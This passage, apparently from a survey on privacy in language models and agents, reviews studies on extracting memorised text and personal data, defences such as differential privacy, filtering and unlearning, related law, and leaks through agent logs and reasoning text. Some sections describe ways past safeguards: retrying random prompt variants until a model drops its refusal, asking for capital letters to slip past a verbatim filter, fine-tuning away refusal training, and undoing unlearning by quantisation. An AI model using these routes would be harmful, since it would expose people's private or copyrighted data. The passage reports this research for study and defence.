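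Commercial models are harder to test because they refuse some requests, filter their output and rarely expose token probabilities. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more until it refused, announced the end of the book or used up the budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away, but the team first had to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 past their refusals.

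The team had no probabilities to compare, so they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. Matches this long are very unlikely to be coincidental. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8 per cent and Grok 3 70.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter and reproduced 4.0 per cent.

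The highest figure is genuine, but most of the experiments recovered at most 10 per cent of a book. The team had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, and they reported the best run for each combination of book and model. They also used different settings for different models, so the figures cannot be used to rank the four companies. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94 per cent of four books, two of them still in copyright.

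Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

### Fine-tuning can bring memorised text back

Teaching a model to refuse does not remove memorised text from its weights, and later training can undo the refusal behaviour. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. (The first author is not the Liu of the deletion experiment.) They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books, excluding each book from the fine-tuning data used for its test. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the longest runs exceeded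 460 words, and fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to extract text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

The paper's main result is that models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. This is much weaker than it sounds, because a word counted as reproduced if it fell within any run of five matching words in any of the 100 outputs the team generated for each passage. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words are far too few and that the summaries give the model many of the book's own words. Cooper, who also worked on the matched-comparison and production-model studies, adds that the team never ran the full procedure on books published after the models' training.

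Liu and colleagues' breakdown of their results supports the first objection. In the experiments that tested unfamiliar authors, 76.6 per cent of the reproduced words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. Liu and colleagues also estimated a floor by scoring each book against outputs for unrelated books. It averaged 11.1 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent in the experiments on unfamiliar authors. But the floor is probably too low, because a summary of one novel can hardly leak the wording of another.

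Cooper nevertheless accepts that the long runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can surface text memorised earlier. There is good evidence for this narrower claim, since GPT-4o produced 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which no summary could explain.

Meta publishes Llama 3.1 405B both before and after assistant training, so an experiment could compare extraction from the two versions. The earlier version scored as high as 92.0 per cent on the five-word measure. Assistant training cut the scores to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Some of that recovery may reflect better use of the summaries. Cooper points out that fine-tuning on machine-written stories raised GPT-4o's score on *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent, while its longest run stayed at 18 words.

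So the clinic's fine-tuning could affect privacy in two ways. It exposes the model to patients' letters, and it may weaken the training that kept the model from revealing text it memorised during the supplier's training.

### Personal data is not like a famous book

Extraction results for *Harry Potter* are a poor guide to the risk for a patient's letter. Famous books circulate online in many copies and quotations, while a private letter may occur only once in the training data. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of ratings on Goodreads and how much of it their models reproduced. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment on a small OLMo 2 model, much of the memorised text consisted of software licences and other boilerplate. However, an attacker seldom needs a whole letter, and a name with a phone number may be enough.

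*Leak It* (2026) tested whether language models reproduce email addresses and phone numbers from their training data. It took 300 documents containing an email address and 200 containing a phone number from the Pile, a public corpus used to train Pythia-6.9B. It gave the model the text just before each address or number and sampled 32 continuations. It discarded any match that also appeared after a mismatched prompt, because the model might write such text anywhere. After this check, Pythia-6.9B had reproduced the address or number from 83 of the 500 documents (16.6 per cent), and a smaller model had done so for 64.

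An attacker who knows nothing about anyone can still collect such data, but can't choose whose data it is. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted GPT-J-6B, another open model, 5,000 times with an empty email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, a bankrupt energy company's correspondence that was in the model's training data. The addresses had to be checked against the training data because a model will nearly always write something that looks like an address where one belongs.

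A model can produce a correct email address that it has not memorised. If a prompt contains the name Maria Keller and her employer's web domain, the model can construct her address from them. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) measures how strongly a prompt hints at the answer in this way. It tested a multilingual model with 560 million parameters and found exact email matches in 25 languages, but the counts were low. Italian had the most, with 17, and English had one. In most languages, the successful prompts scored between 0.8 and 1 for hints. The mismatched prompts in *Leak It* do not rule out the possibility that the model relied on such hints, because swapping the prompt also removes them.

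Phone numbers are better evidence of memorisation than addresses because nobody can work out a stranger's number from their name. Ten correct digits are therefore hard to explain without memorisation, even though they fall far short of 50 tokens. The 50-token rule suits prose, where short phrases are predictable. For phone numbers, the useful control is how often the model gives the correct number for people whose numbers were not in its training data. In the multilingual test, phone numbers were extracted in only eight languages, which is consistent with the suspicion that many of the addresses were guesses.

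There is less evidence on private fine-tuning sets like the clinic's. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuned models predicted the names in a dataset with more confidence than their base versions did. Larger models reproduced more personal details overall, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number for models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. A clinic can't assume that a larger model will leak less, or estimate its own risk from anyone else's figures.

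All these tests also present the prompt alone, whereas an agent's context window usually holds retrieved records and instructions too. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) scored 50,000 passages of web text on three open-weight models, with a relevant document, an irrelevant one or nothing before the prompt. Adding a document suppressed more passages than it exposed. However, most of the exposed passages were exposed in all three conditions, and a few were exposed only when a document was present.

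Nearly all the changes occurred close to the team's threshold, a generation probability of about one in nine million. By the earlier formula, an attacker would need about 20 million tries for a 90 per cent chance of seeing a passage at that threshold. If the clinic's engineers test their model with only the openings of letters, they will probably find the passages most at risk, but they should repeat the test with a patient record in the context window to catch the exceptions.

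## Defences against inversion and extraction

Once the clinic's engineers know which passages their model reproduces, they can try to change what its weights store through private training, cleaning the training text or unlearning. They can also try to control what users receive by filtering outputs, hiding the model's output probabilities or limiting queries, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without these controls.

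### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the usual definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible finished models,

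Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding a patient's letter to the training data hardly changes which model training is likely to produce. The δ term is a tiny allowance for failure, and setting it to zero gives pure differential privacy. Nothing an attacker does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee, so it holds against white-box access, unlimited queries and attacks not yet invented. The guarantee does not prevent inferences from patterns across many patients, such as the clinic's fertility appointments.

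Suppose a patient's letter contains a three-digit door code that a computer chose at random, so there are 1,000 equally likely candidates. An attacker studies the model and names one code. If the engineers had left the letter out, the model would hold no information about the code and the attacker would be right one time in 1,000. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 2, including the letter multiplies that chance by at most e², or about 7.39:

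P(correct guess) ≤ e² × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.74 per cent

The patient's risk may be seven times higher than before, but the attacker will still almost certainly fail.

This guarantee weakens quickly when the code appears in more than one letter. If five letters contain it, it takes five steps to get from the full dataset to one without the code, and each step can multiply the limit on the attacker's chance of success by e². The total factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises the limit to 2,200 per cent. With three letters the limit would be 40 per cent, but with four it already exceeds 100 per cent. The attacker may still fail, but a limit above 100 per cent doesn't restrict the chance of success.

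The clinic could avoid much of this by treating all of a patient's letters as one record, but training would then need more noise. This would not protect a patient whose husband also wrote in and mentioned the code.

### Adding noise to training

The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes each step of ordinary training as follows.

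1. The program picks a random batch of examples, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example, with one slope for every weight.
3. It clips each gradient, scaling down any list whose length exceeds a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size B.
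5. It updates the weights with the result, and a separate calculation, the privacy accountant, brings the total privacy loss up to date.

In symbols, the noisy gradient is

(1/B) × [Σ cᵢgᵢ + σC × N(0, I)], where cᵢ = min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

Wang and colleagues use a variant that rescales every gradient to the same length, which spares the developer from having to choose C.

Clipping prevents any letter, however unusual, from moving the sum by more than C, so noise of roughly that size can hide whether the letter was included. The noise stays the same size as the batch grows, so it barely changes the average of half a million examples but can obscure the average of fifty. Private training therefore suits organisations with enormous datasets, which the clinic doesn't have.

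Each training step uses up some privacy, and the privacy accounting has to include every step in the total loss. Selecting examples at random keeps that total down because any given example is absent from most steps.

### What private training costs

The main test at scale is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google pre-trained entirely with differential privacy and released in September 2025. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. Since the corpus had 13 trillion tokens, a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being used in any one step and was used in about four steps overall. Because each sequence was used so rarely, Google could reach a low ε with a noise level σ of only 0.61.

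The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person or a document. Google's software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts those repeats as separate records. By the door-code arithmetic, seven copies allow a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially lacks any fact that occurs in a single sequence but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. That is fine for the date of a battle, but it does not protect a home address that a harasser has pasted into forty forums. Where data map clearly onto people, as the clinic's letters do, they recommend protecting each user instead.

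Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. It found no exact copies and none within 10 per cent of the original, whereas every non-private Gemma model showed detectable memorisation. The test can miss some memorisation, but for text that occurs once, its result agrees with a mathematical guarantee. This is stronger evidence than exists for any other defence in this area.

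The loss of quality is large. VaultGemma answered 11.24 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.75 per cent for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. Google says VaultGemma is comparable in usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy does not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the individual claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, an average of 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were right. Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same mixture of data but is twice the size, scored 50.3 per cent. GPT-2 XL, released before any of those articles existed, scored 39.1 per cent. Ramesh and colleagues also found that,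 in privately fine-tuned models, the noise spreads probability over more candidate tokens. Private models write something false in place of what they failed to learn, and a patient asking when to stop eating before an operation would be better off with no answer.

Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private pre-training and harms the model's performance less. The same team fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of them on AI products too recent for its pre-training. On those topics its score rose from 32.9 to 37.7 without privacy, and to 33.8 with ε = 16. With ε = 8 it was 31.6, no better than before fine-tuning. The noise did not noticeably harm what the model had already learned in pre-training. The clinic might accept a model that learns fewer new facts, because it wants the model to learn how patients phrase requests across thousands of letters and doesn't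 need the facts in any one letter. But private fine-tuning does not protect people in the supplier's pre-training data, as Google's report stresses.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran a small experiment showing that the repetition bound, which is an upper limit on the risk, can be a poor predictor of the actual risk. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, some of which appeared 60 times in each pass through the data. Although the formal bound is meaningless at 60 copies, the noise kept the model from learning any of the facts at ε = 13 or below.

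No one seems to have privately pre-trained a larger model since VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but VaultGemma is the only private pre-training run it names. Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma as their example in September 2026. Sinha and McKenna found that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose.

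Private training also leaves live prompts exposed. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested GPT-2 Small after private fine-tuning at ε = 2, 4 and 8. At every setting, an attacker with the model's hidden states could match all 1,500 new prompts to the right text. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD defends against someone who holds the weights, while most deployed models expose only their outputs. On this view, the clinic wouldn't need that protection. That is fair as long as nobody steals the weights or uploads them by mistake.

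### Cleaning the training text

Removing duplicates from the training data takes the least effort of any defence and probably gives the most protection for that effort. Software finds repeated passages by searching for identical runs of text or comparing short fingerprints of whole documents, and keeps one copy. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in a widely used web corpus. Models trained on the cleaned corpus emitted memorised text about ten times less often and were no less accurate. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once.

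Deduplication does not guarantee protection, however. A model may memorise a text from a single copy, and deduplication can miss near-duplicates, as happened when researchers deleted passages and retrained a model. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that deduplicating data before differentially private training, a stronger defence, can invalidate its privacy guarantee. The guarantee depends on each added record leaving the others unchanged. If the software removes every text that has a near-duplicate, an attacker can plant hundreds of texts that resemble a target's letter but not one another. The software then removes those texts only if the letter is present, and the trained model can reveal a difference that large.

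Removing personal data before training is a more direct defence. A program looks for details such as names and phone numbers, and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. Whatever is removed cannot end up in the weights, but the program has to catch every mention. If it finds 95 per cent of names and its misses are independent, a name that occurs five times has a 23 per cent chance of being missed at least once. Google filtered certain personal information out of the Gemma corpus, but the non-private models still memorised some of what remained. A letter may also identify its writer without naming her, if she mentions that she is the village vet and has just had triplets. Stricter filtering makes the model less useful, because the clinic's agent has to learn how to handle names and dates.

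Lukas, Salem and colleagues tested private training on the same problem in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), fine-tuning models on legal, medical and email text. Sentence-level differential privacy reduced the leakage, but attackers still recovered about 3 per cent of the personal details. Names recur across sentences, so protecting each sentence doesn't guarantee the same protection for each person. Deduplication, scrubbing and private training therefore work better together than any does alone, provided the developer works out the privacy guarantee for the whole pipeline.

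### Filtering outputs and limiting queries

A filter against verbatim output keeps an index of the training text and blocks any token that would complete a run of, say, ten tokens found in the index, so the model has to choose another. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every exact match, but the model still leaked training data. Asking for the text in capital letters got past the filter because capitals produce different tokens. Sometimes the ordinary prompt also worked because the model changed a word and continued. A filter that also blocks near matches would catch more, but it would stop the clinic's agent from writing the standard sentences that appear in half its letters.

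The filter can also leak training data, because anyone who can tell when it triggers can use it to test guesses about that data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this method to recover private keys from a training set, even where the model had not memorised them. The clinic would have to keep its patients' letters in an index for as long as the filter ran, and give the public a way to query that index.

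Refusal training is another control on outputs, but the book extractions from production models show that repeated attempts can get around it. Ahmed and colleagues sent random variants of their request until a model complied, which took 258 variants for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

Query limits cap how often someone can ask. At 100 queries a day, the 2,300 tries for a one-in-a-thousand passage would take 23 days, or less than three with ten accounts. A limit helps against bulk collection and gives the operator time to notice, but 258 requests from a busy customer would not look odd.

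Hiding confidence scores, too, only slows an attacker down. An operator can round the probabilities that face inversion relies on, or return only the name. Zhou and colleagues note that attackers can compensate with extra queries, better prior knowledge or a substitute model. The measure is even weaker for text, because the answer is itself the private data, and the book extractions needed no token probabilities. Rounding takes the operator little effort, but it deprives honest users of a way to judge the model's confidence.

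### Unlearning

If a patient asks the clinic to erase her letters after the model has been fine-tuned on them, the reliable method is to delete the letters and repeat the fine-tuning from the earlier version of the model. This might take the clinic a few days, but a supplier whose pre-training corpus contained her data would have to repeat the whole training run. Retraining removes her influence only if the clinic also finds and deletes the replies that quoted her.

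Developers therefore look for shortcuts, which they call machine unlearning. A typical method trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. When asked for the deleted text, the model appears to have forgotten it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded the weights of such models to 4 bits each, a routine step for running a model on cheaper hardware. The models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to lose before rounding, and 83 per cent afterwards. Unlearning changes the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. Coarse rounding then sends the old and new versions of a weight to the same value, so a user could restore the deleted text without intending to.

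An attacker who has the model from both before and after unlearning can also compare the two. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and Ren, 2024) found that the difference can expose the text the developer tried to erase.

Fine-tuning revived memorised novels in GPT-4o. Cooper recounts a similar experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and recovered passages from *New York Times* articles. Both results concern refusal training rather than unlearning, but most unlearning shortcuts seem closer to refusal than to erasure. An operator should therefore test them by rounding the model's weights and training it further before telling a patient that her letters are gone.

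### What the law counts as being in the model

European data protection law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so whether it covers a model's weights depends on whether they count as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that regulators must assess each model individually and that a model is not anonymous simply because its weights are numbers. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident; the Board requires both likelihoods to be "insignificant". Regulators must consider every means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

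An output filter mainly protects against extraction through queries. A good filter and a query limit count in the clinic's favour if it keeps the model on its own server, where outsiders are unlikely to reach the weights, but they count for almost nothing if it publishes the model. Private training helps in both situations, and the Board lists it among the relevant measures, along with tests of resistance to attack. The Board sets no value of ε and no threshold for "insignificant". The likelihood of extracting a passage is presumably insignificant if sampling it would take longer than the age of the universe, but surely not if the passage appears in one of every thousand answers. If the model isn't anonymous, keeping it counts as processing personal data, and a patient's request for erasure may extend to the weights.

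Copyright law raises a narrower question, whether the weights contain a copy of a work, and a German court has ruled that they do. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that memorising the lyrics in the model was an act of reproduction, separate from showing them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The court found that the EU's exception for text and data mining covered assembling the corpus but not memorising the lyrics. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics both in the model and in its outputs. An output filter would satisfy only the second part of that order, though it would have made the case harder to prove, because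 the court inferred memorisation from the outputs.

The ruling is not final, as OpenAI has appealed. It argues that models learn statistical relationships and store no retrievable copies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reports that the appeal went to the Munich Higher Regional Court and that there was still no final decision on 31 July 2026. That day, the same Munich chamber ruled against Suno, a music generator, and again found copies in the model. GEMA's prompts had included the original lyrics, but DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO* notes that they gave no melody, harmony or rhythm, and the music was what mattered. Suno can still appeal.

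An English court took a different view in 2025, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that, in the opinion of an adviser to the EU's highest court, the mining exception does permit training on protected works. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* adds that he would let rights-holders opt out, as GEMA says it did. His opinion does not bind the court, and he thought the questions about training were hypothetical in that case.

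American courts have yet to decide whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) sets out the contrary view of scholars who think copyright isn't concerned with copying inside a machine, which communicates nothing to anyone. If Lemley and Cooper are right, a defence that makes extraction difficult could change a model's legal status without changing its weights, whereas under the Munich ruling OpenAI would have to change the weights.

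## What agent logs record and when that counts as a leak

Private training and unlearning act on a model's weights and don't affect the runtime log, which is stored separately. Suppose a patient, Anna Brandt, asks the clinic's agent to move an appointment. The run's log might contain the following entries.

| Entry | What the log records | Private data in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incoming message | Anna Brandt asks to move Tuesday's check-up because she has a custody hearing that day | Her name and the hearing |
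| 2. Record lookup | The tool returns her date of birth, phone number, medication and diagnosis (epilepsy, last seizure in May) | All of it |
| 3. Reasoning text | The agent notes the seizure, infers that she probably can't drive, and decides to look for a time when the buses run | The diagnosis again, and a guess about her driving |
| 4. Calendar search | The tool returns the free times on Thursday and the names of three patients booked around them | Other patients' names and appointments |
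| 5. Booking | The agent writes her name, the new time and "epilepsy review" to the calendar | Her name and diagnosis |
| 6. Reply | The agent confirms Thursday at 10:40 | Only the time |

Someone who checked only the reply would find nothing wrong. The log also contains the guess about her driving, which isn't in her medical record and may be false.

### Why agent logs hold more than ordinary logs

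A typical web server logs one line per request, with the time, the page, whether the request succeeded and how long it took. This is usually enough to debug a fault because programmers can repeat the request and reproduce it. An agent given the same message twice may act differently, so its engineers need a record of what it read and wrote the first time.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging framework that records three layers of an agent's run. The operational layer covers the agent's function calls, their results and their timing. The cognitive layer covers raw prompts, the model's completions and any reasoning text. The contextual layer covers traffic with databases, files and outside services. If the model marks part of its output as reasoning, the framework removes that part from the answer and writes it to the log, so the log may contain text that the user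 doesn't see.

Agent logs also often contain the same information several times. Before each action, the agent runs the model on everything in the context window, including the earlier steps. Anna Brandt's request takes four runs (to look up her record, search the calendar, book and reply). If the log stores the full input to each run, it contains her message about the custody hearing four times and her diagnosis at least three times. Anyone who wants to remove either from the log has to find every copy.

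Engineers need much of this material. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of traces for working out which step caused an agent's failure, treats each step's inputs and outputs as essential to the diagnosis. To keep private data out, its creators ran only public benchmark tasks in a browser with no personal history, then inspected every trace by hand. The clinic can't limit itself to benchmark tasks, because its engineers want to know what went wrong in tasks involving real patients.

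### What monitoring tools capture by default

Whether this text leaves the clinic may depend on a setting that nobody there has looked at. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the names and format of monitoring data, has rules for generative AI. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has software record metadata such as the model's name, the number of tokens and the type of any error. Prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in, and software "SHOULD NOT capture them by default". For sensitive data in production, the conventions recommend keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace. These rules still had development status in that version. By November, the project had moved them to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*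 page.

Sentry, an error-monitoring service, has reversed a similar default. According to its *Data Privacy* page in November 2025, its agent integrations sent only metadata unless the customer switched on the collection of personal data. A year later, the same page listed prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results among the data collected by default. For customers who use Python, the change came in version 3.0 of Sentry's software, according to its *OpenAI Agents* guide. Earlier versions treated this content as personal data and left it out by default.

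The new version protects some content better. In 2025 Sentry's automatic scrubbing skipped the fields that hold AI conversations, so a customer who switched on content collection sent all of it. The default scrubber now replaces email addresses, card and bank account numbers, US social security numbers and access tokens in those fields. It leaves everything else so that conversations stay readable, and it would replace nothing in Anna Brandt's trace. Customers who already recorded content are now better protected, but those who upgraded without checking the setting may be sending conversations that they didn't send before.

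Other products differ in what they record by default. OpenLLMetry, a tool that works with OpenTelemetry, records prompts, completions and embeddings, according to Traceloop's *Prompts, Completions and Embeddings* page. Embeddings are a risk too, since attackers can decode them into text. OpenAI's code on GitHub for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, turns on a setting named "trace_include_sensitive_data" by default. The equivalent is off by default in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, according to NVIDIA's *Content capture* page, and in current versions of Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

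Grafana, another monitoring company, has both defaults in one product. Its *Data handling and privacy* page says that Grafana captures an application's prompts and messages unaltered and keeps them for 30 days unless the customer arranges otherwise. For coding agents, it captures only metadata. If the clinic kept these defaults, Grafana would store its patients' conversations, while its engineers' conversations with their coding agent would stay on the engineers' machines.

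Recording only metadata removes most of the private data, but metadata can still identify people. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who reads exported traces and already knows how many database rows each customer has. In 97 of 240 test runs, the row count in the trace matched only the right customer, even when the export contained no names or content. Someone who knew that Anna Brandt had 214 entries in the clinic's database could recognise her run the same way.

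### Exposure, leakage and harm

A woman's diagnosis may be in the agent's context window, on a monitoring company's server or with her husband's lawyer, and these are very different situations. Private data is exposed when it is present in some part of the system. It leaks when it crosses a boundary to someone or something that should not have it. Harm is what happens to someone as a result, for example if the lawyer uses the woman's seizures against her at a custody hearing.

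The agent can't book an epilepsy review without exposing some information about the patient. The log of that booking becomes a leak when it reaches a company that has no right to hold it, even if nobody there opens it. If a contract entitles the company to hold patient data, a leak happens only when someone without permission reads the log. In either case, the leak may cause no harm, or harm that nobody can trace back to the log.

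These definitions depend on knowing which boundaries data should not cross. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than secrecy or control over one's data. Her later work describes a flow by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. A technician at the monitoring company may reasonably read a trace to repair a fault the clinic reported, but not to find examples for a sales demonstration.

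This account explains why a patient can tell a receptionist about a miscarriage and still be wronged when the same sentence turns up in a software company's database. It is harder to apply where norms have not yet formed, as with agent traces, which most patients have never heard of. Researchers who want to measure leakage therefore tend to replace the norm with something they can check, commonly data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation should use only the personal data a task needs. The principle and the norm can give different results. For example, few patients would object to a receptionist giving a nurse their whole file, even though the nurse needs only part of it.

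### AgentLeak

Lahjouji and Colaco found that every benchmark in their survey tests only one of the places where an agent handles data. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) aim to follow data through a whole run. They identify seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, system logs, and files or records that the agent creates.

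They wrote 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each has a vault of private fields, typically 29, and a list of those the task needs, typically three. Two specialists in the relevant domain rated every field, and a field went on the list only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. Half the scenarios include an attacker. A channel counts as leaking in a run if the detector finds at least one vault field there that is not on the list, regardless of how many such fields it finds or how sensitive they are.

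Between October 2025 and January 2026, El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They obtained 4,979 usable traces, each covering two runs: one by a single agent and one in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent.

| Channel in the two-agent runs | Share of traces with a leak |
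|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

A single agent leaked private data in 43.2 per cent of its final outputs, so dividing the work among agents reduced leaks in the answers but added places for private data to collect. In 41.7 per cent of traces, a message or the shared memory leaked private data but the final output did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss, but it is a share of all traces, including those with no leak. Among traces with a leak anywhere, such an audit would miss about three in five, so their description understates the result.

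Attackers made little difference to how often messages leaked data. Leaks occurred in 69.3 per cent of traces without an attacker and 66.3 per cent of those with a strong one, so most of the leakage must come from agents passing on more than the task needs. The rate depended heavily on the model. Messages leaked data in 28.1 per cent of traces with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2 per cent with Mistral Large, though all five models leaked more often in messages than in final outputs.

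The leak rates also depend on which scenarios are tested. In a smaller group of attack-free scenarios that the team chose for testing defences, the order reversed, with leaks in 48 per cent of final outputs and 31 per cent of internal channels. The team says that these scenarios included more tasks that call for disclosure. Together, the results suggest that internal channels often hold private data that the final output doesn't, but the rate in any particular system may not be near 69 per cent.

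El Yagoubi and colleagues tested logs on only 100 scenarios per model. Private data appeared in the logs of all five models in more than 60 per cent of cases. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it appeared in the logs in 85 per cent of cases and in the inputs sent to tools in 74 per cent. The team attributes the gap to reasoning, since an agent may write down a detail while deciding not to pass it on. Final outputs in this sample rarely contained private data, compared with 27.2 per cent in the full set, so the sample cannot be typical.

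The log test checked only the agent's reasoning for private data, not the complete traces. The clinic's complete traces would contain unnecessary private data in nearly every run, because the lookup tool returns the whole record each time. Newer models have superseded all five in the study and may include less private data in what they write, but the lookup tool would still return the whole record.

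### Private data in reasoning text

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) examined what models write before they answer. They invented 20 people with 26 personal details each and asked models whether to disclose a particular detail in situations such as booking a restaurant table. They told the models to use placeholders instead of real details in their reasoning.

The eight reasoning models mostly failed to follow the instruction to use placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used them most often, in 5.4 per cent of its reasoning texts, and most of the others did so in less than 1 per cent. Real details appeared in between 19 and 78 per cent of the texts. Those two extremes came from two versions of one model, s1-32B and s1.1-32B, so fairly small differences in training may have large effects. Green and colleagues found that the usual cause was simple recall. When asked for someone's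 age, a model writes it in the reasoning text before working through whether to reveal it.

When the researchers made three of the models reason for longer, from 175 tokens to 1,050, the final answers left out private details more often, by about 10 percentage points on average. The share of reasoning texts containing private details rose by about 12 points. A developer who tested only the answers would conclude that longer reasoning improves privacy, even though it would put more private data in the log of a system that records the reasoning.

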